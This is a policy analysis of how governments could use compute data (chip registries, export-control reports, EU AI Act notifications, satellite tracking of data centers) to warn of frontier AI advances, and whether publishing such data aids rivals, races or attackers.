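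Even the column of four failures on specific skills is limited evidence against compute data. A signal that worked 40% of the time would miss four independent cases in a row about 13% of the time. These cases also aren't independent, since Mythos Preview and Astra came five months apart and stood out for the same skill.

A proper test would start by listing every developer whose compute doubled in a given period. Analysts would write down what they expected from each, then count the build-ups that led to no advance. A government most needs the record of these false alarms, because OpenAI's compute is quadrupling every year and almost any advance it makes will therefore follow a build-up.

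## What governments can collect beyond public trackers, and how it becomes a warning

The analyst in those four cases had only what companies published or couldn't hide. A government can start from the same data for free. Epoch AI lets anyone download and reuse its datasets on chip sales, owners, users, imports, data centers and models, as long as they credit the source.

Paid trackers add detail. SemiAnalysis sells models of chip production and data center construction. Its public figures, such as Huawei's output by chip type or the hourly cost of running a TPU, suggest what a subscriber would get. A government shouldn't treat SemiAnalysis's figures as an independent check on Epoch AI's numbers, because Epoch AI uses them in several of its estimates.

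Even with both, an official would know little about who rents the chips in a building, which training runs are under way, where smuggled or secret chips are, and how many chips are in storage. Companies know most of this, so a government has to require reports from them or gather intelligence.

### What companies have to report

| Source | What officials learn | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
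|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed the threshold or will pass it | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Large training runs, and the location and capacity of large clusters | 10²⁶ operations for a run, 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Safety plans, serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
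| US export licenses | The buyer, the purchase order and total chip performance | Depends on the chip and destination | In force |
| US remote-access rule | Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | About 750 H100s | In effect since November 19, 2026 |
| US monthly export reports | Product, quantity, parties and end users in five countries | Shipments that use an exemption for US companies | In effect since November 19, 2026 |
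| EU data center reporting | IT power and yearly energy use | 500 kilowatts of IT power | In force since 2024 |
| Texas large-load law | Requests for grid connections, and backup generators | 75 megawatts | Law since 2025 |

The EU's notification duty comes closest to an early warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan a large run's compute in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

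However, a notice doesn't necessarily show how large the training run is. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer can demonstrate that a model is above the threshold without showing that it is a record. The Act also requires developers to document their training compute and provide the documentation on request, so the European Commission can ask for the figure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both standard ways of estimating it.

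The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations, copyright and training data. Mondaq doesn't mention any questions about hardware.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, would have given the US government information about training runs and hardware. Its threshold for clusters equals about 50,000 H100 equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, less than half the computing capacity of one building at Stargate Abilene. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule for regular reports.

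California's law gives the state some information about risks from models that a company uses only internally, but it doesn't require an inventory of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor in Congress is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models. Those additions would address research automation, which compute data can miss.

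### What export controls reveal

The United States now gets much of its official compute data through export controls. Bureau of Industry and Security rules require a license application for AI chips to include a purchase order and the shipment's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by how many bits each number uses. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

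The number of chips a buyer is licensed to receive can differ greatly from the number it gets. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China. An analyst who assumed that all the chips were H200s and had arrived would have overestimated China's domestic stock by almost half.

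The remote-access rule could help identify tenants. It requires a license for chips that will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP at one data center or several linked ones. About 750 H100s provide that much. With their servers and network, they draw about 1.1 megawatts, far less than the sites Epoch AI looks for.

Suppliers must ask foreign data centers whether their customers have restricted owners. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

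Exporters can now ship chips without a license to US companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if they report the shipments monthly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required details, which include the parties' ultimate parent companies, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They are more useful than customs statistics, which seldom identify the chip.

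The host governments may not have the same information. In early December, Malaysia still had no list of its chip importers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, but only for chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government doesn't expect to introduce its data center bill until 2027. It also quotes an analyst who warns that companies providing only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

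### Energy records and intelligence

Energy records can help find sites that satellite analysts have missed. The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is low enough to include a data center with about 350 H100s, though sites used only for defense are exempt. Like satellite images, power data don't show who rents the building or which chips it holds.

Energy agencies may also face legal challenges. In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use, then abandoned it after the industry sued.

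Intelligence agencies can look for hardware that nobody will report, but they publish too little about this work for outsiders to judge how well they do it. *The Closing Window* notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators to follow, and that governments may keep AI chips at military sites that inspectors can't enter. In such cases, researchers may be easier to track than chips. Relatively few of them can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit the best ones into a secret program without anyone noticing.

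### A registry of chips

A chip registry would replace many of these partial records with one list. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip, and manufacturers give every chip a unique identifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have owners register their chips and the chips' locations. It also suggests registering data centers that draw more than a megawatt, and describes both registries as feasible within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add production records from chip factories and surprise audits.

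With records from both ends, a regulator could calculate:

missing chips = chips made − makers' inventory − chips registered to owners − chips scrapped

A registry could have provided the serial numbers of the roughly 50,000 Megaspeed GPUs that Nvidia couldn't account for and shown who last reported having them. It could also reveal chips in storage, and it would have prevented Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

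A registry of chip owners would reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic, because they rent most of their chips. To cover them, it would need links to cloud companies' customer records, and even those links wouldn't show what a customer was training. But the registry would help regulators check what developers report. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* points out that a regulator can't be confident a developer has reported all its training without a directory of chip owners.

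Chips already in use are also hard to count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records but says it probably would not cover every chip. Governments could press companies to falsify their records, and nobody could prove that a country had no secret data center.

The stock is growing so fast that a registry of new chips alone would still be valuable. If 2026 sales add 25 million H100e to the 20 million sold earlier, a registry started in January would cover about 56% of the world's computing power by the end of the year.

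The size threshold for registration determines how easily a developer could avoid it by splitting a training run across smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that exempts clusters below 16 H100 equivalents. At 35% utilization, 16 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, so matching Grok 4's estimated training compute in that time would take about 5,800 such clusters. With a threshold of 1,000 H100s, it would take about 93. Both figures assume that the developer could split the work without losing efficiency.

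Companies have reasons to resist government collection of compute data. *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that AI laboratories gain a competitive advantage from keeping their hardware private. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips' locations.

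Congress may soon require something similar through the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, which had not passed as of early December. The act would not create a registry of chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

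### The case for reporting stockpiles

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the strongest case for requiring developers to report their hardware. Barnett argues that governments can restrain the training of a dangerous model much more easily than its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. Its developer also makes many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

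A government that wants the option to stop such a model therefore has to know about the hardware before training ends. Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove that option. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse.

At a minimum, he proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. He also suggests outside audits, staff interviews and permanent inspectors at the companies, like those at US nuclear plants.

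Large developers already need an inventory to run their data centers, so reporting it should take little extra work. It is less clear what the government would do with the number. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. A stockpile report therefore can't show when to restrain AI. He concludes that governments should act early, which makes sense if one accepts his view of the danger, but this would be more a precaution than a response to a warning.

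Even officials who doubt the danger would find the stockpile figures useful, because they would have to guess much less about who is at the frontier. But governments might hide chips if they expected reporting to lead to a ban. Barnett himself warns that governments might stockpile compute before a ban.

### From data to a warning

Having the data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize, US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but it didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, almost a month after press reports about the company had caused a scandal.

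A warning system needs a baseline, a trigger, an assigned reader and a planned response. The baseline is a dated record of what is normal, including the largest known training run, the largest site and each developer's estimated compute. It also has to account for growth. The compute at the largest site doubles every seven months, so a new site 20% larger than the previous largest is normal.

A trigger is a written rule for when a change deserves attention. Triggers could include a site with no known tenant that is large enough for a training run bigger than any confirmed one, a developer whose compute is growing much faster than the world's total, or a chip shipment that never appears at its declared destination. Writing these rules beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient sign or exaggerate an ordinary one.

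Each government should make one named official responsible for receiving and reading all of this data, with the authority to ask follow-up questions, because the records are split between different bodies. In Europe, AI notifications go to the AI Office and energy reports go through a separate system. In the United States, export records go to the Commerce Department, while local agencies hold building and air permits.

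The EU's scientific panel can formally raise concerns by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", after which the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work ranges from law to industrial policy. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff that year and is best known for testing models. Neither staff count shows how many people, if any, track compute full time.

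The planned response should start with steps that take little money or effort. An agency can buy a new satellite image, ask the data center's owner who the tenant is, use its legal powers if the owner refuses to answer, and prepare tests for the finished model. It should have much stronger evidence before asking a developer to delay a training run.

### One warning from start to finish

Suppose that on December 1, 2026, satellite images show roofs on four new buildings at a site no tracker has listed. Their cooling equipment matches that of the buildings at Abilene, which have about 105 megawatts of IT power each, so the four would have about 420 megawatts in total. The owner is a small cloud company, and the tenant is unknown.

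The analysts don't know which chips the buildings will hold, so they estimate the site's compute several ways, using the compute per megawatt at other sites and fleets. They compare each estimate with the 100,000 Blackwells, or 253,000 H100e, that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. For the largest training run, they assume that one developer uses the whole site for 90 days at 35% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic.

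| Chips | H100e at the site | Largest run | Capacity compared with Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 508,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.0 times |
| Trainium2 | 317,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 times |
| H100 | 290,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 times |
| Huawei Ascend | 200,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.8 times |

Blackwells are the most likely in a new building outside China. Epoch AI's usual error for a site's compute is a factor of 1.5, which gives 340,000 to 760,000 H100e. Utilization could be off by a factor of 1.3 and the length of the run by 1.4. If these are 80% ranges and the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

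total error factor = exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)²)) ≈ 1.8

The largest run would then be between 1.5 and 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve the result, so the full range is about 0.8 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.5 to 10 times the published estimate for Grok 4. This range is too wide to be much use.

Comparing the site's capacity with the capacity OpenAI used for Astra gives a narrower range. If both runs have the same length, utilization and number format, the uncertainty about them cancels out. The main remaining error is the factor of 1.5, so the new site could support a run 1.3 to 3 times as large as Astra's. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because OpenAI said it used "more than" 100,000 chips.

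Even a run twice as large might not produce a dramatic advance. On the Rosetta Stone scale, doubling training compute adds about 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace. The tenant might also use half the site to serve customers, which would leave about as much capacity for training as Astra's run used.

For timing, Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which would be the end of April 2027. A 90-day run could then finish in late July at the earliest. A cautious official could write:

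> A site with an unknown tenant will probably have 340,000 to 760,000 H100 equivalents by May 2027, if it uses current Nvidia chips and construction stays on schedule. A single developer could use the site for a training run at least as large as the largest confirmed one, which would finish in late July at the earliest. There is no evidence yet that anyone plans such a run, and the estimate cannot show what the model could do. The next step is to ask the owner who the tenant is. If the tenant is an AI developer, testers should seek access to the model before July.

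The owner's answer could identify the tenant within a week. If the tenant is OpenAI, the site adds to a known build-up. If it is a company that nobody had considered capable of frontier training, officials have about eight months to learn more about it.

### False and missed alarms

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the government responds. Asking the owner about the tenant might take a few days of staff time. Stopping all work at the site for a month would waste about $630 million of compute, at the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI appears to have paid in 2025.

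A simple rule is to respond when the probability of a real danger is higher than:

cost of the response ÷ loss the response would prevent

If a month's delay would prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the loss is more than about 1.3% likely. A $50,000 inquiry would be worthwhile even if the probability were one in a million. The 1.3% threshold shouldn't be taken too literally, because nobody can estimate the loss or its probability well. Someone who assumes a large enough loss could use this reasoning to justify stopping almost any run. Repeated false alarms would also make companies less cooperative and officials less likely to take the next warning seriously.

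A warning would produce fewer false alarms if it required the tenant to be unknown as well as the site to be large. A trigger based only on size would have gone off for New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2, whose main users were already known to be at the frontier.

Missed alarms are harder to prevent. Epoch AI's data center list covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and a developer could rent space at several sites that are each below the trigger. Energy records and customer reports could reduce both problems, but they wouldn't have helped with DeepSeek's R1, because its additional training was so small. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a run of that size would set off a huge number of alarms, so an agency also needs early tests of models.

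For every alarm, the agency should record what it expected to happen and what happened. It should also check major advances for warnings it missed.

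## Whether publishing compute data helps rivals or intensifies races

Anyone can download the public data behind a warning like that one, including the company or government it concerns. Publication could show a rival where its competitor stands, push the rival to spend more, help someone attack a data center, or teach smugglers and builders of secret data centers what analysts look for. The size of each harm depends on what the reader could have learned anyway, and a state with its own satellites and spies can learn far more than a saboteur who can only search the web.

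### What a rival learns

A capable state gains little from public trackers, because it can read the same permits and buy the same satellite images. At $3,000 each, new high-resolution images of the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's records would cost about $290,000, which is trivial for an intelligence agency.

The tracker does save labor. Epoch AI publishes the chip owner for 86 of those 96 sites, the street address for 82 and a user for 71, though it marks some of the owners and users as speculative. Matching that many buildings to companies would take a foreign agency's analysts months.

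Smaller states and competing companies gain more from published compute data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that companies may choose not to disclose a large system to preserve ambiguity about their competitive position, and a published estimate removes some of that ambiguity. But competitors also have their own sources. OpenAI gave its investors a figure for Anthropic's capacity months before Epoch AI published its estimates of each developer's compute.

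Public trackers don't contain what would help a rival most, such as the methods a developer is using or the results of its experiments.

### What information does to a race

Whether a rival responds by racing harder is a more difficult question, and two formal models give different answers. In the older one, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down:

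score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large μ means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

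With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

- If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is its capability ÷ (1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety is the gap between them ÷ *e*.

Neither value can exceed 1. Suppose that enmity is 1, μ is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6.

| Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are private | Risk if they are public |
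|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

With private information, the leader behaves the same way in both rows because it can't tell them apart. Publication makes the close race much more dangerous. A laggard with a capability of 1.5 could drop all precautions and score 1.5, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1 without risking a loss. In the second row, the leader learns that it would win even with full precautions, so it takes them.

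Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, publication raises the risk from 33% to 42%. But if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, publication lowers the average risk from 56% to 42%. Capability matters less in that race, so teams that know only their own capability cut many corners, and publication lets those clearly in the lead cut fewer.

Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. In both examples above, it would be zero. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Scaling laws have since given developers a much better idea of what their compute can achieve, and a tracker could not remove that knowledge by withholding its data.

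The newer model drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider two states and leave room for luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, which is probably too small an advantage to justify risking a disaster, and a 65% chance when *m* is 6.

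In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Publishing is therefore dangerous mainly in races where a small lead settles the outcome.

Leads in the AI race have not looked very decisive so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills within weeks, and Moonshot matched the best American models' scores on general tests about four months later. This favors publishing compute data, but if AI begins to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and publishing the same data might then do harm.

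States act on their beliefs about how decisive a race will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending rose sharply. A tracker that presents a ranking of chip holdings as a ranking of power could encourage similar certainty about AI, with much less justification.

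Related work disagrees about how a wide gap between competitors affects risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap increases the risk if the competitors are very hostile. Figures showing the United States far ahead of China in compute could therefore reassure Washington or make Beijing more willing to gamble, depending on how hostile the two governments are.

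These models can't settle whether Epoch AI should publish compute data. Their "capability" includes everything that helps a team win, but chip counts measure only one part of it. The models also assume that public information is correct. In both basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, both states took less care, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

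### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is the best historical case for the view that public information provokes a rival. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States knew about the Soviet satellite program but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not treated the American program as urgent. He raised its priority after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later. But Sputnik was a public demonstration of a working system, so it is more like the release of DeepSeek's R1 than like an estimate of how many chips DeepSeek owned.

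The missile gap shows the danger of having too little reliable information. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40, which meant the Air Force's estimate had been at least 50 times too high.

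Albert Einstein expressed a similar regret about the atomic bomb. He later said he would have done nothing to help build it if he had known that Germany would fail to develop one.

Public estimates of Chinese compute are unlikely to be wrong by close to a factor of 50. The top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million H100e, is 1.7 times its central estimate and about a quarter of the world's stock, so an error of that size couldn't put China ahead. Several groups also publish their methods, so critics can check them, whereas nobody outside the US government could check the Air Force's figures.

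The comparison holds better for exaggerated announcements, which satellite images and chip counts can correct. These data are less help in judging what a rival's models can do.

An overestimate may also be corrected too late to stop a buildup. The United States learned in 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary, but by then it had factories, budgets and plans for a large force. It went on to build that force and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965.

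### What officials have done with compute figures

The clearest case of officials acting on published compute data is the US response to Chinese supercomputer announcements. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the US government often sanctioned Chinese organizations soon after they announced new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s, because it suspected military uses. It blacklisted the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The paper describes the sanctions as a likely reason for China's growing secrecy.

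Publication in this case led to restrictions, which probably then reduced publication. The secrecy had a limited effect on what outsiders could observe. The number of new Chinese systems in the paper's dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and the dataset continued to cover 10% to 20% of China's computing performance.

Chinese companies often hide the details of individual sites, but officials still publish national totals, so the government evidently doesn't consider those totals secret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports one such total, released at a Chinese industry conference, of 788 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

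In the United States, the Federal Reserve has used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, and think tanks use compute estimates to argue about export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Such an argument could easily influence a licensing decision, and China might respond by spending more on its own chips.

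There is no public evidence that a tracker's estimate has helped a rival or intensified a race. No US or Chinese official is known to have cited one as a reason to spend more on AI. Governments rarely explain their budgets in that much detail, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that trackers have no effect. Both governments also had stronger reasons to spend, including the AI models themselves.

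### Attacks on data centers in the Iran war

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026) describes this as the first deliberate wartime attack by a country on commercial data centers. Amazon said drone strikes had hit two of its sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain and taken them offline, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026). Banks, payment services and phone companies in the region reported disruptions.

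On March 31, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and the next day it struck Amazon's site in Bahrain again. In July, the Guards claimed to have destroyed that site with cruise missiles in retaliation for a US attack on an Iranian nuclear project. Bahrain had not responded to the claim when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reported it. In September, *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, relayed a report that Amazon could not restore its infrastructure in Bahrain or the UAE. Both articles rely heavily on Iranian sources and need independent confirmation.

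None of these accounts mentions an open map or a public tracker, and no public evidence shows that Iran used one. Iran may still have done so, since a military is unlikely to announce how it chose its coordinates. But it had easier ways to find the sites. Amazon opened its Bahrain operation in 2019 as its first cloud region in the Middle East. Data Center Map, a commercial supplier, has sold data on data centers for more than 15 years, and its current product includes addresses and coordinates. Epoch AI, by contrast, generally limits its list to sites that began operating in 2024 or later.

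Iran doesn't appear to have picked its targets by computing power. The Revolutionary Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to design and track assassinations, and their list of targets also included Boeing, Tesla and JPMorgan Chase. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington had turned the Gulf's data centers into sites that also served the US military. If that is why Iran targeted them, hiding their chip counts would not have protected them.

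A tracker could still help an attacker choose among sites whose locations are already known. Epoch AI's records show which buildings are operating, roughly how many chips they hold and who probably uses them. A state with reconnaissance satellites could work out most of this without the records. A small group that wanted to disrupt one developer might not be able to work it out, so the added risk comes mainly from attackers with few resources. The size of that risk is a guess, because no known attack has relied on such data.

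### What smugglers and secret builders learn

Trackers also publish their methods, which shows people with something to hide what analysts look for. A smuggler who read Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs records would learn to give a shipment the same false description in both countries. Someone building a secret data center would learn that analysts identify sites by their cooling fans, generators and substations.

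A government planning a secret site would already know to hide it from satellites, and the site would still give off heat and need power even if the government had read a list of visible features. Smugglers have fewer experts, so they may learn more from published analyses. But mislabeling goods is an old trick, and nobody has shown that a smuggler changed methods because of a published analysis.

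Publication has done more documented harm to the analysts' own sources. Pilz and his coauthors removed the description of how they found Chinese systems from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports no longer contained the relevant text or now served malware. Linking to a revealing page can therefore cause it to disappear, leaving other analysts without the evidence.

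### How trackers limit what they publish

The same concern shaped *GPU Clusters*, an older Epoch AI dataset of more than 500 large computing systems. The dataset gives full details for systems outside China and Hong Kong. For Chinese systems, it removes the names and links and rounds the values to one significant figure. Epoch AI says it keeps the complete Chinese records private "to protect the data sources", and doesn't mention attacks or arms races.

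Rounding makes some entries proportionally less precise than others. A published value of 10,000 chips could represent 9,500 to 15,000, while 90,000 could represent 85,000 to 95,000. The errors partly cancel out in a national total, but outsiders can't check individual entries without names or links.

Epoch AI no longer maintains that dataset. Its newer data center hub, by contrast, names Huawei's campus at Horinger, gives its location and estimates its chips and power. Epoch AI doesn't explain the change, but the evidence is different. The Horinger estimate relies heavily on satellite images, which Huawei can't take offline as it could a web page.

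Trackers could restrict their data in several other ways, and each makes the data less useful for a different purpose.

Publishing only totals would protect individual sites, but it would also hide mistakes. Amazon's own count of its Trainium2 chips showed that Epoch AI had overestimated them by about 0.7 million H100 equivalents, or 5% of the world total at the time. If Epoch AI had published only the world total, nobody could have spotted the error. Totals also can't show where or when the next large increase will come.

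Delaying publication would make the data much less useful because compute is growing so fast. At the recent growth rate, a tracker that published its figures six months late would show the largest site's compute at about 55% of its current level. It would also report that a data center's roof was finished only after the building had probably started operating, which would remove most of the advance warning.

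Publishing only a data center's city is a milder restriction. Jatevo, which runs a free map of more than 6,000 data centers, does this for cloud regions because cloud companies don't publish exact addresses. Readers can still use the capacity and dates, but they will find it harder to buy an image of the right building or find its permits. This gives very large sites little protection, because an attacker could search a county for one, as Epoch AI's analysts did in Mississippi.

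Restricting the data to approved users would preserve all its detail. It would keep out a casual saboteur, but a capable state could get an account through a front company or steal the data. Journalists, researchers and officials from small countries would be the most likely to lose access.

If revealing a source might cause trackers to lose it, they could still publish what they found and withhold how they found it. Readers would have to take those entries partly on trust, so trackers should mark them clearly and let a few independent researchers check the original evidence.

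### The case for publishing

Open data lets people who don't trust each other check the same claim. The Federation of American Scientists used commercial images to check announcements by Khazna and xAI, and suggests that such images could be one way to monitor future AI agreements. If the United States accused China of building an undeclared site based on secret intelligence, other governments would have to take its word or ask it to reveal its sources. With a public image and a published method, they could repeat the analysis.

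Smaller countries benefit most from published data, because few of them could afford to follow the whole industry. Malaysian officials had no list of chip importers. The public comparison of customs records gave them a reason to look into server exports, at no cost to them. But a country with no analysts of its own may accept a mistaken figure without question.

Publication also lets people who live near these sites check whether the sites comply with their permits, as with xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. Patrick Quirk, who mapped data centers and published the results, argues that people can't seriously discuss how well a system would survive a failure until someone has listed its parts. The attacks in the Gulf support his argument, because banks and payment services there turned out to depend on a few buildings.

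These benefits are more certain than the harms, at least for data from sources anyone can use. A tracker should be more careful with details that are hard to find elsewhere and would mainly help an attacker, such as a building's internal layout or security arrangements.

### The files a government would keep

The balance is different for information that governments might require companies to report. Sastry and colleagues list leakage of "sensitive strategic and commercial information" among the risks of governing AI through compute. A government file could contain the tenants of each data center, the dates of planned training runs and the serial numbers and locations of chips. Foreign intelligence services can't buy any of that from a satellite company, so they would have a strong reason to steal it.

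Theft of the government's compute data could do all the harm critics fear from public trackers, and do it more effectively. A rival would learn who was about to start a large run and where. Smugglers would learn which shipments officials suspected. Companies might also report less honestly if they expected the data to leak.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such systems and using techniques that protect privacy. Agencies could also collect less information. To follow up the warning about an unlisted site, officials needed the tenant's name and the number of chips, but not the tenant's code, data or customers' names.

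Dividing the records among several agencies would limit what a thief could get from any one of them, but it would also recreate the problem that a single responsible official is meant to solve. One compromise is to routinely give that official each developer's total compute, and leave the detailed records with the companies or agencies that hold them until a particular warning justifies a request.
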